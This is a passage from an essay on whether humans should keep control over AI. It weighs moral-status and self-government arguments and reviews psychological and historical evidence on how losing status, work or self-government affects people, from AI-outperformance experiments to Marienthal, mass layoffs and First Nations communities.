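Williams has a more persuasive reply. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because the people he is talking about can speak for themselves and demand reasons. With other animals, Williams says, how we should treat them is the only question there could be. This distinguishes preferring humans to other animals from racism, but it doesn't help in the same way with AI that can argue. Williams likewise says that anyone who thought only about how we should treat his aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

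If AI is conscious, the defence of preferring human rule has to rest on limits to loyalty. A mother may spend her savings on her own son's education, but if she is a judge she may not favour him in court. Racism goes far beyond such limits by denying people basic rights, and loyalty to humanity would do the same if it permitted cruelty to conscious machines. The group's power also matters. Williams observes that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. A complete handover would make humans, who are dominant today, a subordinate group.

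Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category, which depends on genes or on who can interbreed. He imagines people discovering that half the population is made of silicon, and expects they wouldn't much care. Grau agrees about the reaction but argues that people care about the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and would go on counting their silicon neighbours as human. This gives some support to Sutton's view that we can choose whether to regard AI as our own. But those neighbours had always shared a human life, and an AI ruler might share very little of one.

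### Three claims about human priority

People who want humans to stay in charge may believe that humans matter more than AI, that it is acceptable for humans to favour their own kind, or that it is acceptable for humans to keep control of what they built. How defensible these claims are depends partly on whether AI has moral status, meaning its interests count for their own sake.

| Claim | If AI has no moral status | If AI has moral status |
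|---|---|---|
| Humans matter more | True | Hard to defend, except as "more to us" |
| Humans may favour their own | Yes, and the AI has no complaint | Yes, within limits |
| Humans may keep control of what they built | Yes, as with any machine | Building it is not enough of a reason |

If AI has no moral status, Shiller's case for replacement fails, because replacing humans with unconscious machines would leave nobody whose life could go well. But an unconscious system could still govern well, so people would have to judge AI rule by its results and its effect on their freedom.

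If AI does have moral status, the claim about control needs the most revision. Making an AI would not entitle humans to own it, just as parents do not own their children. Moravec's proposal to build machines that enjoy their bondage doesn't solve this problem. Breeding humans who liked to obey would not entitle anyone to keep them as servants, because they would still be subject to domination even if they were happy.

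People can claim the right to govern themselves without claiming to own anyone or to be worth more than others. In 1905 Norwegians voted by 368,208 to 184 to end their union with Sweden. They could do so without believing that a Norwegian mattered more than a Swede, or even that Norway would have the better government. Because researchers have no agreed test for whether AI is conscious, the right to self-government is a safer basis for human rule than any claim that humans are superior.

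The Swedes, however, had their own country. Conscious AI systems living under human laws would be more like residents without a vote, and could reasonably ask for political rights. The human position is therefore strongest before such systems exist, because declining to build them would leave nobody without rights. Once they exist, people who want to keep control of them will owe them reasons, which the systems will be able to dispute.

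## What being outperformed by machines does to people

Some of the dislike of AI rule may come from hurt pride. In 1917 Sigmund Freud described three blows that science had dealt to humanity's self-regard. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people are animals, and Freud thought his own psychoanalysis had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. The historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth in 1967, arguing that people would have to stop thinking of themselves as fundamentally different from machines. More recent writers propose superintelligence as the next blow, because people now take most pride in their intelligence.

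The historical evidence for this idea is weak. The Church taught medieval Christians in Europe that nine orders of angels stood between them and God, so they did not think they were the cleverest of God's creatures. It is also unclear whether people saw the centre of the universe as a place of honour. In 1610 Galileo assured his readers that the Earth moves and is not the place where the universe's refuse collects, which suggests that some of them thought of the centre as the bottom. If a whole civilisation could live for centuries believing that angels were cleverer, people don't seem to need to be the cleverest.

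Medieval Christians believed that angels had superior minds, but angels didn't compete with people for jobs or in scholarship. Christians also believed that God had become a man, not an angel, to save them. Their example shows that people can accept superior minds that don't compete with them and that leave humans an important role. It is weaker evidence about how people will respond to a superior mind that they work alongside and consult on their phones.

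A mathematician whose field AI has overtaken could be unhappy for three separate reasons: a machine does her work better than she does, an ability she thought set humans apart turns out not to, and other people may stop needing her work. Any of these can happen without the others. Cranes lift far more than weightlifters, but few people ever thought that lifting set humans apart. A translator can lose clients to a program that is cheaper but slightly worse than she is. Someone who has never written a poem may feel that people are less special once an AI writes a good one.

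### Losing to a machine at a task

Yaar and Erel (2025), in *Who's Better?*, asked people to search for particular symbols printed on cubes while a robot did a similar task beside them. The robot seemed to do better than the participant, worse or equally well, and the two never interacted. People who sat next to the better robot had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities than the other two groups, and they searched less accurately. The task was trivial and the effect could have been brief, but people evidently compared themselves with a machine without being asked to.

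Defeat can also change how people see the winner. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined tying with or losing to a person or an AI in a poker tournament. Participants were generally more willing to work with an AI than with a person on a later, unrelated task. But those who imagined losing to the AI trusted it less and doubted its goodwill and integrity. This may be partly because good poker players deceive people. But that doesn't explain why these participants also thought the AI less competent, which looks more like resentment at losing.

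Other experiments found that AI made people more confident. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports eleven experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw a piece of creative work, were told that either an AI or another survey taker had made it, and rated how confident they were that they could do better. The work was the same in both cases. The table gives Cohen's $d$, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, for five experiments with about 400 people each. At $d = 0.5$, the average person in the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group.

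| Work that participants saw | Extra confidence if the label said AI ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Joke | 0.27 |
| Cartoon caption | 0.45 |
| Poem | 0.49 |
| Drawing | 0.56 |
| Short story | 0.67 |

In the story experiment, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written the story volunteered to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. The extra confidence seems to have been unfounded. Everyone in the cartoon experiment wrote a caption, and three judges who didn't know which group had written each caption found the two groups' captions equally funny.

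Participants were more confident because they thought AI was bad at creative work. The effect was smaller when the task was to summarise facts, which people expect AI to do at least as well as a person. This fits the robot experiment, in which people also felt better beside a rival that seemed weaker. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. If people have come to think better of AI's jokes and stories since then, the boost in confidence may have shrunk, and it could eventually turn into the discouragement that Yaar and Erel found.

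### Which traits still seem human

Status threat is the sense that one's group is losing its rank or distinctive worth, and researchers were looking for it well before people had chatbots. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots at work. Some viewers learned that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only obey. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to human identity, and also to jobs, resources and safety. They were also more opposed to robotics research, and the practical threats often explained this opposition better than the threat to identity did. The design also mixes the threat to human distinctiveness with fear of losing control, because a robot that can ignore orders is alarming whether or not it makes humans less special.

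The best-known experiments on distinctiveness also predate the current generation of AI. In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. They had drawn up a list of 20 human attributes. People thought AI largely shared ten of these, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, and included having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main test, in which about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

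People who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. They didn't lower their ratings of logic or language, which surprised the researchers. This reaction is mild and perhaps healthy, because deciding that love and friendship matter more than arithmetic does a person little harm. But it requires that some attributes stay out of AI's reach, and two of the ten on the list, a sense of humour and a personality, already look less safe than they did. Participants read the articles in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day would still react.

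A newer set of experiments in China, reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that people consider abilities less essential to humans when machines seem to have them. The experiments focused on agency, the capacity to think and act. In the first, with 240 people, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots were still primitive, like the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and a third read nothing. All three groups then rated how essential abilities such as planning and communication were for humans. The ChatGPT group's average was 4.65 on a seven-point scale, against 5.20 for the Roomba group ($d = 0.59$) and 5.01 for the group that read nothing ($d = 0.46$).

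A second experiment, with 350 people, found the same result, with averages of 4.85 and 5.27. People's sense that the line between humans and machines was blurring explained about a fifth of that difference. In a third experiment, 330 people read arguments that robots' agency either was or wasn't like a human's, and the averages were closer, at 4.63 and 4.84. In both later experiments, people rated the importance of being able to feel above 6 on average, whatever they had read. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such drop because they asked about abilities like calculation, which people had long since stopped considering special.

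The scale makes this hard to interpret, however. It ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", so a participant who had just read that ChatGPT plans well might have answered closer to the robot end without thinking any less of human planning. The participants were also all Chinese, so the answers may differ elsewhere.

People also defend human distinctiveness by finding fault with the machine. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, recounts a prank in which someone posted a real Monet online, presented it as an AI-made imitation, and asked what made it worse than the real thing. Art lovers replied at length that it was flat, lifeless and without emotion.

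So far the reaction has been to push the machine away, but people might also start to see themselves as more like it. *LLMorphism* (2026) uses its title as a name for the mistaken belief that human minds work like large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper argues that this belief could spread because people have always taken fluent speech as a sign of a human mind. When a machine speaks fluently, they may reverse the inference and conclude that human thought is only predicting the next word. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

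Some experimental evidence points to a related effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional skills, people credit them with something like a human mind, and then judge actual people, particularly employees, to be less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities that no human could have. If this holds up, the loss of distinctiveness may harm waiters and call-centre workers even if they don't feel that their own identity is threatened.

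### Giving up one's place to a robot or to a person

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) examined what people mind about losing a job to a machine. Participants read about a firm that could cut costs by replacing its employees with either new staff or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that the studies covered almost 2,000 people in North America and Europe. When participants imagined other employees losing their jobs, 67% preferred human replacements, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own.

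The reversal makes sense if being replaced by another person is the greater insult, because it seems to show that you could have been better in a way that being replaced by a robot does not. Participants thought a robot was worse for their economic future, but Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that the threat to the self outweighed this worry when the job was their own. Fuchs told the Technical University of Munich (2019) that people who had lost work to a robot would therefore have less need for help with their self-esteem and more need for new skills.

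Participants only imagined these losses, and the robots of 2019 were quite unlike the people they replaced. An AI that writes the same reports as a dismissed employee, in better prose, may make the comparison more painful. In both of the study's scenarios, the firm also still needed the work done, so participants didn't have to imagine that nobody would ever need work like theirs again.

*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) comes a little closer to that. The experiment asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone judged the same three slogans, but half believed a marketing professional had written them and half believed an AI had. At the end, participants could offer their own slogan.

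The AI label lowered people's sense that the task was meaningful by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect. It also made them 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan, a fall of about 13%, since only 26% of participants offered one. This fall came mainly from the Dutch sample. People who thought an AI had written the slogans also rated them as less creative and less persuasive, so a belief that the AI wrote better doesn't explain why fewer of them offered a slogan.

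This is the opposite of what happened with the short story, where the AI label made more people volunteer. But Reich and Teeny's participants compared the AI with another survey taker, while the Dutch and Americans compared it with a professional. People may take a professional's involvement as a sign that a campaign is serious and worth some trouble, and AI slogans as a sign that nobody cares much about it. Nikolova and her co-authors point out in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* that their participants judged output but never worked with an AI system. They think small effects could still add up for workers who see AI output all day.

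### Go, chess and mathematics

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated", though he had also fallen out with the Korean professionals' association in 2016. His case has become the standard example of someone losing his calling to AI, but other leading players reacted differently. Ke Jie lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in 2017 and went on to win more international titles. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals and found in 2023 that human play had become better and more original since programs overtook it.

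Chess has done even better. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat, and millions of people watch games between players who are weaker than the programs on their phones. Spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure. Organisers can also keep programs out of a tournament, so the human champion still wins a real title.

Mathematicians can't protect themselves this way. A chess federation can ignore a computer's games, but once an AI has proved a theorem, no person can be the first to prove it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns pairs of points exactly one unit apart. Graduate students told Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, about the result. He writes that they were "morose" and thought everything might soon be over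 for young scientists like themselves.

The reactions became stronger after OpenAI published solutions to more than a hundred problems on October 6. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, cried so hard that night that he woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University told Thompson that he felt exhilarated on some days but that there was also "enormous grief".

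In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results complete science fiction. Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant part of mathematics. He was "stunned", but the solutions at least showed that his idea was useful.

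Some mathematicians are delighted. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has spent years teaching computers to check proofs, and in September he published a post about his project on Fermat's Last Theorem titled "Anthropic has beaten me to it". A month later, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he said he was "extremely excited" about the future of mathematics, but he thought many colleagues were in one of the first four stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining and depression. One mathematician warned in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) that without adaptation there would be no mathematics left in 50 years.

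In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel responded in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), which she called "an existential crisis of a post". She noted that machines have been better than people at sums for decades, which mathematicians didn't mind because they had never thought sums were the important part. They had kept pure reasoning for themselves, so Pagel's worry is about distinctiveness. The graduate students worried, more practically, about whether anybody would still need them.

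Programmers have gone through a slower version of the same change, and their complaints are different. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly, so he was comparing himself with what a person using AI could do. The Anthropic employee who no longer knew what they had been doing had lost track of the work itself. Other people who use coding agents reassure themselves that the AI only writes the code while they still do the thinking, which resembles how Santoro and Monin's participants treated love and humour.

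Such testimony shows how people react but doesn't establish lasting harm. Most of it was given within days or weeks of a shock, and Proofs and Prompts explicitly set out to record the community's "gut feeling". People who weren't very bothered had less reason to write about it. To test for lasting harm, researchers would have to follow the same mathematicians for years and compare them with colleagues whose fields AI hadn't affected.

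### Whether a fall that everyone shares would hurt

AI could overtake everyone without changing how people rank against each other. People compare themselves mostly with colleagues, neighbours and siblings, so a machine that outperforms them all may bother them no more than a crane that can lift more than they can. Two facts support this objection. Some people would rather lose their job to a robot than to another person, and people still play chess even though computers play it better. Laboratory studies of competition also support it. *How Does Collective Self-esteem Influence Confrontational Behaviors and Emotional Responses* starts from the finding that people who compete against computers are less aroused, less engaged and less inclined to feel threatened than people who compete against humans.

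In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson imagines a future in which AI makes the discoveries, and asks what fraction of people are needed for discovery now. Most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food, so he suggests that the few who do research "should just get over ourselves". He still thinks something would be lost. Two separate questions are whether family and art would be enough once nothing depended on people, and what unemployment or the loss of self-government does to a group.

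The robot beside the cubes lowered people's self-esteem when they had no human rival, which is evidence against the objection. But each participant saw only their own defeat, and some may have concluded that they were unusually slow. A better test would tell half of the participants that the robot beats everyone. If their self-esteem did not fall, that would support the objection.

A more serious problem is that some people will fall further than others. Nikolova and colleagues review several studies in which AI helped beginners and weaker workers most, at least in straightforward tasks such as writing and coding. Suppose an expert writes ten reports a week and a beginner five, and AI raises this to twelve and eleven. Both produce more, but the expert's lead shrinks from 100% to 9%, so AI has lowered her standing relative to another person. In complex tasks, AI can instead help skilled people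 most, because they are better at telling which of its suggestions to follow.

The owners and builders of AI may meanwhile rise a long way. Duminil-Copin's "they" seems to refer to OpenAI, which is a group of people with a better machine. To that extent, other humans defeated him, and the objection doesn't make the defeat hurt less.

Some losses may get worse when everyone shares them. In an opinion piece for VentureBeat, the technology founder Louis Rosenberg imagines that you meet a colleague, and an AI in your ear tells you his name and reminds you to ask about his wife's operation. He thanks you and asks about your recent promotion, probably because his own AI told him to. If you were the only one with the device, you would seem thoughtful, but when everyone has one, neither of you can tell whether the other cares. Rosenberg has no data to support this or his broader fear that even a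 benevolent superintelligence would demoralise people who always had access to a better mind than their own.

### What the Whitehall studies cover

The best-known evidence that rank affects people's health as well as their pride comes from the first Whitehall study, which began in 1967 and followed more than 17,000 male civil servants in London. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. Death rates also differed between the middle grades, where men had steady office jobs and were not poor. Smoking and other known risks explained only part of the difference.

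These men ranked below other men, who were paid more, lived in better houses and gave them orders. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about the effects of ranking below a machine, let alone of a fall in rank that everybody shares. It also can't show that rank itself caused the deaths. The economists Anne Case and Christina Paxson reanalysed the second Whitehall study in 2011 and argued that health and circumstances in childhood help to explain both who gets promoted and who stays well.

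That second study, which began in 1985 with 10,308 men and women, bears on the objection because it examined control over work as well as rank. Michael Marmot and colleagues reported in 1997 that low control over one's work contributed more to the difference in heart disease between grades than any other factor they examined. Rank is relative, so it can survive a fall that everyone shares, but everyone can lose control over their work at once. If AI chose every official's tasks and could overrule every decision, the whole civil service could lose that control while its grades stayed in the same order.

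## What happens to groups that lose their role or self-government

No society has yet lost its place to AI, so evidence about the effects on people has to come from groups that lost something similar in other ways. Some lost their work, some lost self-government, and some only feared losing their position at the top. Many also became poor, and some suffered violence and the theft of their land. A population that peacefully gave up power to a benevolent AI might be spared all of that, so it matters how much of the harm in each case came from the loss itself, which is hard to tell.

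### A village whose factory closed

Marienthal, a village about 20 miles southeast of Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that shut in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what a team of psychologists found there in the winter and spring of 1931–32. The researchers kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day, and checked the children's packed lunches. They also ran a free clinic, a clothing collection and a course in pattern design, so that people would not see them only as observers.

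The villagers had far more free time than before and did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently acquired more books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60%, despite a special rate for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27%, although it cost more than twice as much. Researchers watching the main street saw 39 of 68 men stop at least three times on their way, compared with 3 of 32 women. One man's account of the end of his morning was "in the meantime midday comes around".

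The women still had households to run, and their sense of time stayed intact. Many wanted the factory back, even though working there had meant doing housework half the night. One said the day she returned would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

From the hundred families it knew best, the team estimated that 23% of the village was "unbroken", 70% "resigned" and 7% "broken". Resigned families kept their homes in order and cared for their children but had stopped making plans. Broken families were either in despair or apathetic.

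Poverty is the main confounder. Household income had dropped to about a quarter of its former level, and some families ate cats and dogs. Unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, resigned families 30, despairing families 25 and apathetic families 19. Benefit rules set most of these incomes, so hardship probably caused apathy more often than the reverse. Many more families might have stayed unbroken if they had had plenty of money.

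The benefit rules also penalized villagers for keeping busy, since any paid work could end their relief. One man lost his after earning a little by playing the mouth organ. People living on a secure income from AI would presumably not face that penalty.

Poverty is harder to blame for the empty library, since borrowing was free, but hungry people may not feel like reading. A woman who had known most of its books said she now had other problems.

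The study has other weaknesses. In 1971 Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had never stated its sampling procedures and had developed its categories intuitively. About sixty people, mostly young and probably among the most energetic, had already emigrated. The historian Clavey (2019) also places the work within Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class, where it mattered a great deal whether unemployment made workers rebellious or passive. The library's records are therefore more reliable evidence than the label "resigned".

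Some of the damage was temporary. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people thought they were about to starve, and ten in 1930. Jahoda and colleagues also suspected that unemployed families would reach despair at a higher level of income in places where their neighbours still had jobs. If so, it helped a little that almost everyone in Marienthal had lost their work together.

### Deaths after mass layoffs

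Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, used much better data and a less subjective outcome. They matched Pennsylvania workers' earnings records with death records up to 2006. Their main sample was men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They compared those who left during a mass layoff between 1980 and 1986 with similar men who did not.

In the year after losing their jobs, the men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If this increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. The absolute numbers were small, because few men of this age die. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 other men.

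Firms might have dismissed their sickest workers first, which would produce the same pattern. To check, the economists compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. The results were similar in size, so earlier illness is probably not the explanation.

Lower pay may explain much of the rise in deaths. Displaced men who stayed in work in Pennsylvania earned about 40% less than expected in the first year and about 15% less 11 years later. Once the researchers allowed for changes in earnings, the remaining long-term effect of the layoff on deaths was small and statistically insignificant. They caution that this doesn't prove that lower pay caused the deaths, since depression, for example, could reduce both a man's earnings and his chance of survival. Their records also lack information on health insurance, which many Americans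 lose with their jobs. In the European studies they cite, Swedish men died at higher rates for up to four years after their workplace closed, but a Finnish study found no such effect.

This is fairly good news for people whose income is secure. But most of these men went back to work for less pay, so they lost a good job but kept their place in the economy. The study can't show what happens to people who keep their income and are never needed again.

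### Retirement as a contrast

Pensioners stop working permanently but usually keep an adequate income and their neighbours' respect. As a partial example, Sullivan and von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs after 60 had almost no long-run increase in mortality, perhaps because they could soon draw a pension and use Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

Comparing pensioners with workers is misleading because illness makes many people retire. Researchers therefore look for rule changes that let some people stop work earlier than others. Hans Bloemen and colleagues (2017) studied Dutch civil servants who unexpectedly became eligible for early retirement. Retiring reduced the men's chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues (2010) studied Austrian manual workers after a change in unemployment insurance let those in some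 regions leave work up to three and a half years earlier. Leaving early instead raised men's chance of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, and it made no clear difference for women.

So stopping work can be harmful under some conditions, but it is not harmful in itself. Many of the Austrians were unemployed before they drew a pension, and leaving work that way may have been less respected and less welcome than the way the Dutch civil servants left.

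Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) come closest to isolating the effect of esteem. They followed long-term unemployed Germans into official retirement. These people had no job before or after, and their days stayed much the same, but they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. Life satisfaction changed little among people who retired from a job. The economists attribute the gain among the unemployed to no longer breaking the social norm that people of working age should have a job.

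If AI did nearly all work, the norm of working might fade, and everyone without a job could feel more like a pensioner. But pensioners can say that they have done their share, and a 25-year-old whose work had never been needed could not say that. Pensioners also keep their political power when they retire, and they vote more than most people do.

### Local control in British Columbia

First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis, lost their self-government in British Columbia through force and law. Settlers and the colonial government took most of the land without treaties, and epidemics killed a large part of the Indigenous population. From 1885 to 1951, Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony central to public life among many coastal peoples. From 1927 to 1951, it also made raising money for land claims an offence. The government and the churches took generations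 of children from their families and sent them to residential schools, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages.

In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde ask why some of British Columbia's roughly 200 First Nations communities, known as bands, have had many youth suicides and others none. In their first study, which covered 1987 to 1992, the annual suicide rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. But more than half of the bands had no youth suicides, while fewer than a tenth accounted for over 90% of the deaths.

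The two psychologists think that people need to see themselves as continuing over time to care about their future. In earlier research at a psychiatric hospital, they asked adolescents to explain how they were still the same person despite the changes in their lives. All but two of the actively suicidal patients failed, while the other patients generally succeeded. The psychologists suspected that communities need a similar connection with their past and future, and looked for signs that bands had preserved or regained one.

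| What the community had | Youth suicides a year per 100,000 | Rate in communities without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18 | 121 |
| A band-run school for most pupils | 71 | 116 |
| An early start on land claims | 87 | 147 |
| Some control of health services | 89 | 125 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99 | 124 |
| A building for cultural use | 99 | 129 |

Communities with none of these six features had a rate of 138, and those with all six had no youth suicides.

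The numbers behind these rates are small. The study counted 97 deaths in all, and only 2,201 young people lived in self-governing communities. Over five years, a rate of 18 among them means two deaths:

$$\frac{2}{2{,}201 \times 5} \approx \frac{18}{100{,}000}.$$

If the self-governing communities had had the same suicide rate as the others, they would have had about 13 deaths instead of two. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap if the deaths are independent, but suicides often cluster within a community, and two more deaths would have doubled the rate. The absence of suicides in communities with all six features is even weaker evidence, because those communities were at most a subset of the self-governing ones.

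The follow-up study, covering 1993 to 2000, found the same uneven pattern. More than half of the bands had no youth suicides, about 90% of the suicides occurred in 12% of the bands, and bands that had none in the earlier study generally had none again. Chandler and Lalonde also combined measures such as unemployment, crowding and education into an index of poverty. Its correlation with suicide was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Nearly all of the bands were poor, so this result doesn't show that poverty is harmless, but it suggests that differences in poverty don't explain why suicide varied between bands.

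They report that suicide was again strongly related to their measures of continuity, now nine in number. In a separate 2007 study, Darcy Hallett and the two psychologists found that youth suicide was almost absent in the few communities where at least half of the members could hold a conversation in their own language. The data can't show whether language or self-government matters more.

They also can't show that either one prevents suicide. A community in less distress may find it easier to negotiate with the government, so the influence could run the other way, or a third factor could explain both. Figures for whole communities can't establish whether the young people who died felt less control over their lives than their neighbours did.

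The communities compared had all lost control long before, and some had since regained more of it than others. This is still a rare case in which self-government varies while poverty and a history of coercion are widespread. The Canadian state kept ultimate authority over every band, including those with the lowest rates. If local control did protect young people, a population under AI might benefit from running its own schools and clinics even after it had lost the final say. That would favour limited forms of handover, such as a night-watchman AI, over an AI that ran everything.

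### When a way of life stops making sense

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear writes about the Crow, a people of the northern Plains. Plenty Coups, their last traditional chief, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the late 1920s but would say little about the years after the buffalo disappeared. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet in those years he had taken up farming and travelled repeatedly to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear asks what the remark could mean if it is true.

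His answer is that the Crow could no longer meet, or fall short of, their own standards for living well. A Crow warrior could once plant a decorated coup-stick in the ground during a battle to show that he would not retreat past it. By the 1880s, the buffalo were gone, the Crow had moved onto a reservation and the United States had ended warfare between the tribes. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but it would no longer be an act of courage.

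Lear also uses Plenty Coups's story to explain what a people can do next. As a boy, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that a storm flattened every tree in a forest but one. That tree was the home of the chickadee, a small bird that listens and learns from others. The elders took the dream as a warning that white settlers would overrun the country, and as advice on how to survive. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, and says it takes a different kind of courage from the warrior's. It is a commitment to a good future that people can't yet describe because the ideas needed to describe it don't exist.

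In practice it meant negotiating, going to school and borrowing from others. The Crow had given up their own Sun Dance in about 1875, when its connection with war no longer had a point, and in 1941 they learned a new one from the Shoshone.

This was not a peaceful transition. Smallpox had killed many of the Crow, commercial hunters had destroyed the herds they lived on, and the United States repeatedly pressed them to give up land. An 1851 treaty recognised about 38 million acres as theirs, and the reservation today covers about 2.3 million. With so many disasters at once, nobody can say how much of Plenty Coups's grief came from the loss of standards. He may simply have been heartbroken or unwilling to talk. Lear presents his reading as a possible meaning of the words and doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups had in mind.

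The idea doesn't depend on violence. Superior machines could make it impossible to be a good provider or the first to prove a theorem, however comfortable people were. Radical hope would then require people to work out new standards for themselves. The Crow could do this partly because they kept some land and some say in their own affairs.

### Fear of losing dominance

Humans would also be losing a dominant position, and the nearest evidence on this comes from groups that still have most of the power and worry about their future. In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz analysed a survey of about 1,200 Americans questioned in October 2012 and again in October 2016. Those who had lost a job or whose finances had worsened were not significantly more likely to move towards Donald Trump. Changes in people's views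 on trade, China and whether some groups should dominate others predicted their votes better. In a second survey, of about 3,000 people, those who thought that white people, men and Christians faced more discrimination than minorities, women and Muslims were more likely to support Trump. Mutz concluded that white Americans feared for their own standing at home and for their country's standing in the world.

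The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data later that year and disputed her interpretation. Mutz had counted opposition to trade with China mainly as a sign of status threat, but a voter may oppose it out of fear for her job or for America's rank. Morgan argued that the second survey could not separate the two motives, and that the first was consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. Mutz defended her interpretation in a published reply.

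The dispute is hard to settle because both sides' arguments depend on what the same few survey questions measure. The study is also about votes, so it can't show whether a loss of dominance makes people ill or unhappy. It is more useful as a hint about timing. White Americans still held most of the country's wealth and high offices in 2016, so if Mutz is even partly right, people can react strongly to a loss of rank that they only expect, and a backlash against AI could begin well before people lost their primacy. But the rivals these voters had in mind were other people, whom they could outvote.

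### Comparing poverty, coercion, lost esteem and lost control

Four things that often occur together could explain the harm in these cases. "Control" in the table means a group's say over its own affairs.

| Case | Poverty | Coercion | Lost esteem | Lost control | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | Severe | Some, through benefit rules | Yes, though shared | Over work, not government | None of the four |
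| Pennsylvania layoffs | Large fall in earnings | Job loss not chosen | Likely, not measured | Over work, not government | Poverty, in part |
| Voluntary retirement | Usually little | Little | Little | Little | Loss of the work role alone |
| Germans retiring from unemployment | Little change | Little change | Esteem regained | Little change | Esteem |
| British Columbia | Widespread | Severe | Severe | Varies between communities | Control, in part |
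| The Crow | Severe | Severe | Severe | Severe | None of the four |
| American voters in 2016 | Disputed | None | Feared | Little | Esteem, but the data may not allow it |

A comfortable, peaceful loss of primacy would by definition involve no poverty. If the Pennsylvania study is a fair guide, the absence of poverty would probably prevent most of the long-run increase in deaths and much of the misery seen in Marienthal. The handover would also involve little coercion for the generation that agreed to it, though not necessarily for its descendants.

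People might or might not still lose esteem. The German pensioners' experience suggests that people can be idle without shame when society doesn't expect them to work, and a loss of status seems easier to bear when everyone shares it. But people would also know that the machines no longer depended on any human, which pensioners have never had to accept.

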